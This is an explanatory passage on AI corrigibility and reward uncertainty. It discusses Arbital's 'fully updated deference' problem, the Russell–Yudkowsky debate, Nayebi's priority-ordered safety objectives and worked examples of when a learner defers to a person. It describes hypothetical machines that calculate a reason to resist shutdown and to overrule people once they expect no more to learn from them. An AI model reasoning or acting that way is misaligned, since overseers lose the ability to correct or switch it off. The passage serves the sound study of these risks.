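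They also find that deference weakens when the person makes mistakes or when asking carries a penalty. In most of the failures they describe, the machine pauses or looks for more information instead of carrying out the action the person rejected, which is much less dangerous than ignoring the person entirely.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes a more serious incentive to stay on. A machine thinks that people have one of three goals and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely. Suppose the machine would achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, or 50 by dividing its effort between the remaining two. If people would achieve 60 on their own, shutting down seems best.

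But the machine can also prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 100. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the underlying point that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is still information to gain.

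Arbital argues that designers would defeat their own purpose if they kept the machine uncertain forever by making the right goal impossible to learn. The machine defers because it expects people to act on the right goal, but if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation can resolve the uncertainty, the machine maximises the average of the remaining rewards, as it would a known reward.

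The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this argument between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replies that staying on to observe is an action that people might object to. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem, but if it might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the machine has the usual reason to let people decide. He also says that a machine would become sure of a terrible goal only if its prior had excluded everything better, and that if the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that delivers 99.9% of the benefit, people would probably still be far better off with the machine than without it.

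Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the reward functions that remain plausible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down.

Defenders of reward uncertainty can start by assuming that the prior includes the true reward and that the model of human behaviour is correct. Under those assumptions, the machine resists shutdown only when it calculates that shutting down would be worse by people's own standards, and on average it is right. If it is wrong more often than its probabilities imply, the prior, the model or the computation is faulty, and such faults would threaten almost any approach.

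One reply is that people want an off switch because they expect faults like these. Many researchers who want one doubt that anyone will soon write down a suitable prior, or that behaviour can identify human values even with unlimited data. They hoped that uncertainty would protect people from such errors. It cannot do so in the long run, because the same prior and model determine both what the machine pursues and when it accepts correction. A comment on Freedman and Gleave's article similarly argues that human mistakes do little harm if the machine models them correctly, but that a wrong model of people or a prior that is too narrow causes trouble once the machine has finished learning.

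The two sides therefore differ mainly about calibration. Russell's position requires a prior that gives real weight to the true reward or something close to it, and a demonstrator model accurate enough for the evidence to point to that reward. If no behaviour can distinguish two rewards, evidence never changes the prior's odds between them, so those odds have to be right from the start. If all this holds, the machine's probabilities are calibrated whatever it has observed, including an attempt to switch it off. But they are calibrated only on average over people, and the machine could wrongly overrule someone with unusual wishes much more often than the average person.

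Yudkowsky's position requires the posterior to converge on a wrong reward under every available rule, and the resulting error to be catastrophic. Earlier examples show that a posterior can narrow around a wrong reward when a feature is missing or the person has a consistent bias, but they involve small tasks and don't establish how large the error would be in a powerful machine with a broad prior. If the machine would not run out of things to learn soon, or if models of human behaviour improve quickly enough, uncertainty could be useful for a long time without being a permanent safeguard.

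Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference an objective in its own right. The design has five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and task reward. Because no amount of task reward can outweigh deference, the machine doesn't need a calibrated reward posterior to stop when told. Engineers would still have to specify the deference objective correctly.

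### Leftover uncertainty and the person's decision

The dispute mixes two questions. One is whether the uncertainty left in the posterior could change which action is best, and the other is whether the person's decision carries information about that uncertainty. If the answer to either is no, the covariance in the formula for the gain from deferring is zero, as three versions of the hotel example show.

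| Rob's posterior | Alice's answer | Covariance | Loss Rob expects from being overruled | Gain from deferring, as Rob calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | Right 90% of the time | 9.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| −40 to 60 | A coin toss | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 to 15 | Right 90% of the time | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the second row, Rob is very uncertain, but Alice's answer is unrelated to the hotel's value. Arbital's machine, whose uncertainty can never be resolved, is in the same position. In the third row, Alice's answer is actually informative, but given his posterior, Rob expects to learn nothing from it.

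Uncertainty that past behaviour can't reduce may still be a reason to defer, because a new decision can reveal something the old ones did not. For example, the learner may know only that a commuter values the train 1 more than the bus. More choices between those two can't show whether the commuter prefers the train to a bicycle worth 0.75, but letting the commuter choose between the train and the bicycle can.

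The learner's expected gain from deferring to the commuter depends on its prior. If its prior variances for the train and the bus are both 1, it values the commuter's decision at 0.17 and defers as long as the commuter errs less than 29% of the time. If its prior variance for the bus is 0.01, it values the same decision at 0.0003 and stops deferring once the error rate reaches 0.1%. If that smaller variance is wrong, the learner will override the commuter when it most needs correcting.
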